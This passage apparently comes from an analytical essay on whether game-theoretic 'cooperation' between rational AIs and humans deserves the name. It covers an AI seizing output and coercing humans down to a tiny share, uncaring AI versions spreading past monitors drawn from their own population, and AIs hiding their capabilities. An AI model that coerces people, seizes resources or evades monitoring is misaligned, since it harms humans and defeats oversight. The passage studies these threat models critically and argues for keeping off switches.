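The model so far has a single AI with fixed values. In practice, developers make many versions, and some spread more than others. Mohseni considers versions that multiply each generation in proportion to the resources they keep. For example, if a caring version leaves humans 20 percent of the resources and an uncaring one keeps everything, the uncaring version grows from 1 percent of the population to half in about 21 generations.

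Penalties can stop uncaring versions from spreading. Suppose monitors catch an uncaring version with probability q and take away a fraction σ of its resources. It then keeps 1 − σq on average, and it spreads only if σq is less than the share that caring versions give away. If the penalty is half its resources, a 50 percent chance of detection is enough to make it die out. At 30 percent it still spreads, although going from 1 percent to half now takes about 76 generations. The expected penalty has to be larger when caring versions give away more. If they left humans half of all resources, it would have to be at least half.

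If the monitors are themselves AIs from the same population, protection weakens as uncaring versions spread among them. Suppose humans receive a share of 0.2, the penalty is half an uncaring version's resources, and detection starts at 80 percent but falls as fewer of the monitors care. The uncaring versions then die out if they are less than half the population and take over if they are more than half.

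Developers and customers also shape which AI versions spread. Mohseni counts it as a penalty when a developer retires a version or customers abandon it, and notes that this is closer to domestication than to natural selection. Such selection could strongly favour caring AIs, as long as people can identify them and are still the ones choosing. Identifying them gets harder if capable AIs hide what they can do.

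One very caring AI wouldn't solve the problem. If several AIs care about humans to different degrees, each would rather another AI provided for them. Mohseni shows that an AI gives something only if every AI that cares more has given all it has. The most caring AIs therefore keep the least and grow the slowest. If even one AI with resources falls short of the required α, the human share eventually drops to or below the level that restores the pre-AI baseline. Mohseni recommends choosing monitors from outside the population they monitor. These would have to be people, or AIs that gain nothing when the AIs they check keep more for themselves.

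## If humans get almost nothing, is it still cooperation?

Suppose humans end up only slightly above their floor despite trade, law and the AI's own values, but the AI still gets a little out of human work. In the game with seizure, say the AI gets 4.8 a round by seizing everything, which leaves the human with 0.1. Life before the AI was worth 1 to the human.

The human works in every round. The AI shares in one round out of twenty, chosen by public lottery, and takes in the rest. The human averages 0.15 and the AI 4.9. If either departs from this arrangement, the human withholds and the AI seizes from then on. With a β of 0.98, neither gains by departing.

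Nobody is fighting, both sides keep their word, and both do better than they would if the arrangement collapsed, but the human has lost 85 percent of what it had before the AI existed. People who agree on these facts can still disagree about whether to call this cooperation.

### What game theorists mean by the word

In the prisoner's dilemma, "cooperate" is just the name of an action. The human cooperates by working and the AI cooperates by sharing, so in this arrangement the human always cooperates and the AI cooperates 5 percent of the time.

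When game theorists call a whole arrangement cooperative, they usually mean that it is a lasting equilibrium in which the players do better than they would by punishing each other. The arrangement here qualifies, because humans get 0.15 rather than 0.1 and the AI gets 4.9 rather than 4.8. Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that because the folk theorem sets only a lower limit on each payoff, it generally allows equilibria with high welfare. They are right, but the theorem also allows an equilibrium in which humans get only 0.15.

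Bargaining theorists would instead ask whether both sides do better than at the disagreement point, which is what each would get if cooperation broke down. In this game the answer is again yes. Once the human withholds, seizing gives the AI its highest payoff, so a breakdown would leave the human with 0.1. The two tests can give different answers. In the earlier game with attacks, the human's 0.2 a round was above its minmax value of 0.1 but far below the 1 it would have had in a breakdown.

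A third usage defines cooperation by its failures. Clifton uses "cooperation failures" for badly inefficient interactions, including destructive conflict, coercion and social dilemmas. The arrangement is efficient, because no other pattern of play would make one side better off without making the other worse off. Its coercion wastes nothing, because a threat that works never has to be carried out. If an AI frightened people into obedience and never needed to hurt anyone, the result would not be a cooperation failure by Clifton's definition, even though Clifton lists coercion as one.

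### Adding up everyone's welfare

In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) proposed a research field to help humans and machines "find ways to improve their joint welfare". They take the parties' preferences as given and consider the problem of improving joint welfare fairly unambiguous for any given situation and set of agents.

A lot depends on which situation one starts from. If the AI can already seize everything, moving to the arrangement raises both payoffs. If one starts from life before the AI, the human falls from 1 to 0.15. Adding the two payoffs together doesn't settle the matter either, since the total has risen from 1 to 5.05 while the human lost most of what it had. (It also assumes that human and AI payoffs have a common unit.)

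Dafoe and colleagues say that cooperation is impossible only when the parties' interests conflict completely, and that this is rare. Suppose the AI gets 4.95 by seizing. The AI and the humans still share an interest, because both prefer Work/Share to Withhold/Take. But nothing they could do together would give both of them more than seizure does. So whether this game offers an opportunity to cooperate depends on whether the baseline is Withhold/Take or seizure.

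They also point out that an action that lowers one player's payoff and raises another's can create a common interest where there was none. This bears directly on the 0.15, because the human in this arrangement has no such action. It can reward the AI only by letting the AI take from it, which is wasteful, since the human loses 1.5 points for every extra point the AI gains.

If the human could transfer payoff directly, the two could work and share in every round and produce 6 a round between them. The human could then pay the AI 1.9, leaving the AI with 4.9, as before, and the human with 1.1. That is more than the human had before the AI existed, even though the AI makes the same threat. The AI would probably ask for more, and Nash's solution with threats would give it 5.35 and the human 0.65. Still, the human gets so little largely because it has no good way to pay. Where direct payment is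 possible, the arrangement without it is a cooperation failure in Clifton's sense, because it wastes 0.95 a round.

Dafoe and colleagues define coercion as trying to get something from someone "through threats or the use of force". They contrast it with cooperation, which at least makes the cooperating parties better off, while coercion may not. The arrangement is both coercion and cooperation, because the AI gets the human's work by threatening to seize everything, and both are better off than if it carried out the threat.

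They accept that the two are often mixed. Punishment helps sustain cooperation, and people who sign a contract expose themselves to punishment on purpose. So a background threat alone can't disqualify an arrangement as cooperation. The even split in the Work/Share game also depends on a threat.

They are optimistic about skills that serve both purposes, such as understanding other parties or making credible commitments. They hypothesize that large and widely shared gains in cooperative skill tend to be good overall, partly because gains in coercive skill cancel out, as they do when two chess players both train. This canceling depends on the gains being widely shared, because if only the AI gets better at coercion, no human gain offsets it.

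### Mutualism in biology

Biologists call a relationship between two species mutualism if both do better than they would living without the other. The baseline is living apart, not what one species could do to the other in a conflict. Mohseni applies this standard to humans and AI. The AI gets 4.9, slightly more than the 4.8 it would get with all the resources and no human help. The human gets 0.15, compared with 1 without the AI, so the relationship isn't mutualistic.

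Very unequal partnerships can last a long time, which makes them useful test cases. Mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply most of its energy, descend from free-living bacteria. Most of their genes have since moved into the host cell's nucleus, and Mohseni notes that this put the host in control of them.

A mitochondrion dies outside a cell, so almost any treatment by its host leaves it better off than it would be alone today. It is much harder to say whether it is better off than its free-living ancestor was.

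"Life without the AI" is ambiguous in the same way. It could mean life before the AI, which was worth 1, or life if the AI vanished after people had forgotten how to farm without it and closed their own hospitals. If the second were worth only 0.12, then 0.15 would count as a benefit. On this reading, the more helpless an AI made people, the more easily it could claim to be helping them. Mohseni avoids the problem by fixing the baseline at what humans had before the AI.

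Mohseni also counts domestication as a mutualism, but one in which the first species gains considerable control over the second's breeding and care. Biologists measure benefit by fitness, roughly how well a lineage survives and multiplies. By that measure chickens have done very well, since there are several for every person, but few people would think a hen in a battery cage is well off. By the same measure, an AI that kept eighty billion people alive at a payoff of 0.15 each would be an excellent partner. Mohseni avoids this conclusion by using payoffs instead of fitness, and remarks that becoming the domesticated partner is exactly what people who hope for mutualism with AI hope to avoid.

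Mohseni claims only that the hope for mutualism relies on the pre-AI baseline, not that this baseline is the right standard for judging the relationship. A standard of fair division would give different answers. If an AI multiplied the world's output a thousandfold and humans ended up with 1.01 times what they had before, the relationship would be a mutualism, but humans could reasonably object to their share.

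### Hume's powerless creatures

In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), the Scottish philosopher David Hume imagined rational creatures living among us who were so weak that they could never resist us, or make us feel their resentment however badly we provoked them. He thought we would owe them "gentle usage" out of humanity, but no justice. They could have no property, because they would hold whatever they had only by our permission. He wouldn't call our dealings with them society, since society requires some degree of equality.

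Hume held that the rules of justice exist because they are useful to people who need each other's restraint. If one side has nothing to fear or gain from the other, the rules have no use and so don't apply.

The human in the arrangement is almost such a creature. It can show its resentment by withholding, but this lowers the AI's payoff only from 4.9 to 4.8, or about 2 percent. Hume doesn't say how much equality is enough, but it is hard to believe he would have thought 2 percent was. The human could still hope for gentle usage, but Hume thought only compassion and kindness would secure that, and a purely selfish AI has neither.

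Hume gives a reason to be careful with this argument. He says that the situation he describes is plainly that of humans towards animals, but that Europeans, being so much more powerful than Indigenous peoples, were tempted to see them in the same way and threw off all restraints of justice and even of humanity. The stronger side decided for itself who counted as powerless. An AI would be deciding whether we count as powerless, and it would benefit from deciding that we do.

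### A starting point without force

In *Morals by agreement*, Gauthier (1986) tried to derive morality from self-interest, and few other philosophers have relied on it as much. Even so, he doesn't accept every bargain that the powerful can get.

In social contract theories, people reach an agreement from some initial situation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on contractarianism compares to the "no agreement position" in bargaining theory. The economist James Buchanan took this starting point to be whatever results when people don't cooperate, and the game theorist John Harsanyi took it to be the threat point. In the game with seizure, both starting points give the human 0.1 and the AI 4.8, so the arrangement looks like a gain for everyone.

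Gauthier rejects both. Before any bargaining, he removes whatever one side has gained by making the other worse off. He calls this condition the proviso, after John Locke's requirement that people who take land leave "enough, and as good" for others.

His story about masters and slaves shows why. Holding slaves by force is a burden on the masters and terrible for the slaves. If the masters put away their whips and the slaves kept serving voluntarily, everyone would seem to benefit. But the former slaves would then have no reason to go on serving, because only the whips had made the terms attractive. According to Torek (1994), Gauthier holds that it is rational to comply with a bargain only if its initial position was non-coercive. A blog post on the book, *24. Morals by Agreement* (2009), quotes him on someone who seizes the products of another's labour and then says "let's make a deal".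 The victim may have to accept the deal but won't voluntarily comply with it.

As a prediction about AI, this is too hopeful. The masters in the story gave up their whips, but the AI in the arrangement can still seize everything in any round. The human keeps working because a patient player loses more by stopping, so the arrangement doesn't depend on voluntary compliance. Gauthier says that cooperation without the proviso "tends to be unstable" and depends on things like ideologies and differences in technology. Such differences have often disappeared over time among humans, but the gap between people and an advanced AI might only widen.

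The proviso is also hard to apply to an AI. It compares each side's situation with what it would have had without the other. The human would have 1 without the AI, but what the AI would have without humans can be read in two ways. If we imagine the AI alone in the world with all the resources, it would have 4.8. Seizing everything then doesn't improve its situation and only removes the loss caused by humans' presence, which the proviso may permit. If we instead take into account that humans built the AI, it would have nothing without them, and seizing everything would clearly be taking advantage of them. Gauthier's proviso protects humans only on this second reading.

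John Rawls objected to such bargains regardless of their origins. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he wrote that "to each according to his threat advantage" is not a conception of justice. One of his targets was an example by the philosopher Richard Braithwaite, in which a pianist and a jazz trumpeter live next door to each other and spoil each other's music if they play at the same time. Braithwaite used game theory to divide the evenings between them and gave the trumpeter 26 out of every 43. The trumpeter gets more because he would rather they both play at once than neither play, which gives him the stronger threat. Rawls thought that this had nothing to do with fairness. The AI's 4.9 comes from the same kind of advantage.

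Rawls distinguished cooperation from activity that is merely coordinated, for example by orders from a central authority. He held that cooperation includes fair terms that each participant could reasonably accept. A human who works every round because a lottery assigns the work and a threat enforces it is closer to being coordinated than to cooperating.

### Threats, offers and unfair prices

Robert Nozick's essay *Coercion* (1969) gives a way to tell whether the AI is threatening the human or making an offer. For Nozick, a proposal is a threat if refusing it would leave someone worse off than they would be in the normal or morally expected course of events, and an offer if accepting it would leave them better off than that.

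The normal course of events and the morally expected one can differ. Nozick considers an owner who beats a slave every day and promises to skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does a certain job. This is an offer compared with what normally happens, but a threat compared with what ought to happen. Nozick says that in such cases we should use as the baseline whichever course of events the person receiving the proposal would prefer. The slave would prefer not to be beaten, so the proposal is a threat.

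By this rule, the AI is threatening the human even if seizure has become normal, because the human would prefer to be left alone and morality presumably requires the AI to do so. But suppose an AI never seizes anything. It buys energy on the open market until people can afford only enough for a payoff of 0.1, then offers them work that raises their payoff to 0.15. The payoffs are the same as in the arrangement, but nobody has made a threat. The offer would count as a threat only if the AI was morally obliged to leave people more energy than they could pay for. That may be true, but it is a claim about what AIs owe humans, which can't be derived from the payoffs.

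Even a real offer can be unfair. In *Exploitation* (1996), Alan Wertheimer examined deals that both sides agree to and benefit from, but in which one side takes unfair advantage of the other. In an English case from 1903, two ships were in danger, and the master of a tug refused to provide a rope for less than £1,000. Paying £1,000 was much better than being wrecked, but the court still reduced the payment to £200.

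Wertheimer's standard for a fair price is roughly what well-informed people would pay in a competitive market where neither side can exploit the other's special need. This works well for a tug, but it might not help much with human labour in a world of advanced AI. If several AIs competed for the human's work in the example, they could bid the human's payoff up to 0.3, at which point the AI gets 4.8 and would do as well by seizing. If many humans competed to work for one AI, they would bid the payoff down towards 0.1. The arrangement's 0.15 falls between the two, and even 0.3 is far below what the human had before the AI. A wage could therefore be fair by this standard and still leave people much poorer than they used to be.

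The tug's master also hadn't caused the storm. In most of Wertheimer's puzzle cases, the stronger party could have walked away and left the weaker one in trouble that already existed. In the arrangement with the AI, the AI is responsible for both the trouble and the terms for getting out of it.

### Doing something together

All these tests concern what people get or how the terms came about. Michael Bratman's *Shared Cooperative Activity* (1992) is about how the participants relate to each other, for instance when two people sing a duet or paint a house together. Each responds to the other's intentions and actions. Both are committed to the joint activity, though perhaps for different reasons, and each is prepared to help the other do their part.

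Bratman doesn't count coerced activity as cooperation. If I intend that we go to New York together, and my plan is to throw you into the boot of my car, we may both arrive, but we haven't cooperated in getting there. An arrangement that leaves humans with almost nothing is also coerced, so it isn't cooperation either.

The arrangement provides more mutual help than one might expect. If the human falls ill and can't work, the AI would give up almost a whole round's payoff to help the human recover, because at a β of 0.98 keeping the arrangement going is worth about 4.9 to it. But the AI helps the way an owner repairs a valuable machine, and stops once the repair costs more than the machine is worth.

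Two players who split everything evenly under the grim trigger don't meet Bratman's standard either. Neither is committed to helping the other, and one mistake ends the even split for good. The size of the human's share doesn't determine whether there is anything like a partnership, and the folk theorem doesn't address motives or intentions.

### The tests side by side

| Test | What it requires | The arrangement (0.15 and 4.9) |
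|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium above the minmax values | More than 0.1 and 4.8 | Passes |
| Gain over the disagreement point | More than a breakdown brings, here also 0.1 and 4.8 | Passes |
| Efficiency, as in Clifton | No outcome that is better for both | Passes, unless the human can pay the AI directly |
| Joint welfare, as in Dafoe and colleagues | An improvement for those involved | Passes if measured from seizure, fails for the human if measured from life before the AI |
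| Mutualism, as in Mohseni | More than 1 and 4.8 | Fails for the human |
| Hume's condition for society | Some equality of power | Fails, or very nearly |
| Gauthier's starting point | No gains from making the other side worse off | Fails, if one counts where the AI came from |
| Rawls's fair terms | Terms that don't reflect threat advantage | Fails |
| Nozick's offer | No threat | Fails |
| Wertheimer's fair exchange | Mutual gain at a fair price | Mutual gain, at a price whose fairness depends on the market |
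| Bratman's shared activity | Mutual help without coercion | Fails |

If the human could pay the AI directly and ended up with 1.1, the relationship would be a mutualism. But it would still rest on a threat, and it would still fail the tests of Rawls, Nozick and Bratman.

### The case for the narrow sense

Most game theorists would call the arrangement cooperation and see no scandal in it, and they have good reasons.

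Anyone who knows the payoffs can check whether an arrangement gives both sides more than their minmax values. People who disagree completely about what AIs owe humans can still agree that 0.15 is more than 0.1. The richer definitions of cooperation need a baseline, and each candidate has problems. Life without the AI could mean the past or a future without it, and Gauthier's proviso might even permit seizure.

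The richer definitions also exclude things that nearly everyone calls cooperation, such as arms control. Conitzer and Oesterheld discuss disarmament, in which two rivals reduce their weapons in turn, each checking that the other has kept up before going further. Each rival might well be better off if the other didn't exist. A treaty between them would then fail the test for mutualism, and it would also reflect what each could do to the other.

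The human gets 50% more under the arrangement than it would after a seizure. If seizure meant extinction, the arrangement would give humans a poor future instead of none. Someone who turned it down because it wasn't true cooperation would be giving up that benefit over a question of vocabulary.

### What the word leads people to expect

The trouble is that most people who hear that AIs will cooperate with us don't picture 0.15.

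Even more strangely, under the narrow sense an AI can make its conduct cooperative by gaining the ability to seize output. Before the AI could seize anything, the human's minmax value was 1, so no equilibrium could have left the human with 0.15. An AI that took the rest anyway would have been breaking the peace. Once the AI can seize output, the same division of the same output becomes an equilibrium in which both sides gain.

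Ravi and Sona are in the same position as a powerful AI and humans. Once Ravi has a gun, Sona sells him her $500 car for $200. Both do better than if she had refused and he had fired, but few people would call the sale cooperation.

The word "cooperation" can't both describe equilibria neutrally and promote good outcomes, at least not when the equilibrium gives humans a payoff of 0.15. Dafoe and colleagues say they prefer "Cooperative AI" to labels such as "game theory" or "strategic interaction" because it conveys the social purpose of the research. They also want the term to have a precise scope so that it doesn't become vague. Both aims are reasonable, but they conflict in this case. A defender of the narrow sense can reply that technical words often differ from everyday ones, as "work" does in physics, but physicists didn't choose that word to convey a social purpose.

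This matters most when someone uses the theorem to argue that a safeguard is unnecessary. If the promised cooperation can be worth 0.15 to humans, there is good reason to keep an off switch and to worry about who controls the chips, but a person who believes that AIs will cooperate anyway may not see it. The narrow sense of "cooperation" is fine in a paper that prints the payoffs. Anyone who uses the word to argue about what people should give up or build should also say what humans would get, and compared with what.

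### Would rational AIs cooperate with humans?

The claim that patient, rational AIs would cooperate with humans changes a good deal from one definition to another.

In the narrow sense, cooperation is possible in the game with seizure as long as the AI gets less than about 4.93 by seizing. Even then it isn't assured, because withholding and seizing in every round is also an equilibrium.

If cooperation means mutualism, the human has to get more than 1. The AI can then get at most 4.33, so it will agree only if seizing would bring it less than that. If seizing would bring it between 4.33 and 4.93, patient AIs can cooperate with humans in the game theorist's sense but not the biologist's. The arrangement lies in this range. Below 4.33, mutualism is possible but not guaranteed, because the human's minmax payoff is still only 0.1. If cooperation means an even split, the limit on what seizing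 can bring is 3.

Gauthier would treat the claim as one about rationality, because he thinks rational agents accept the proviso when they expect to gain from cooperating. An AI that can get 4.8 by seizing doesn't expect to gain from any deal that leaves the human with 1, so it has no reason to accept the proviso. The human then falls outside morality for much the same reason that Hume's powerless creatures fell outside justice. Patience doesn't help, because even an AI willing to wait forever would be offered at most 4.33.

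On Nozick's definition, the claim that rational AIs would cooperate means that they would make offers and not threats, but being rational doesn't imply that. This AI risks very little by threatening to seize, since it would get 4.8 if it had to follow through. On Bratman's definition, the AI would have to give up the threat and take some interest in the human's part in the work. The claim would then be about the AI's motives, and being patient doesn't give an AI those motives.

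Much of the disagreement would disappear if the AI couldn't seize anything. The human's minmax value would return to 1, which was their payoff before the AI. Every arrangement that counted as cooperation in the narrow sense would leave the human better off than before, and game theorists and biologists could both call it cooperation.
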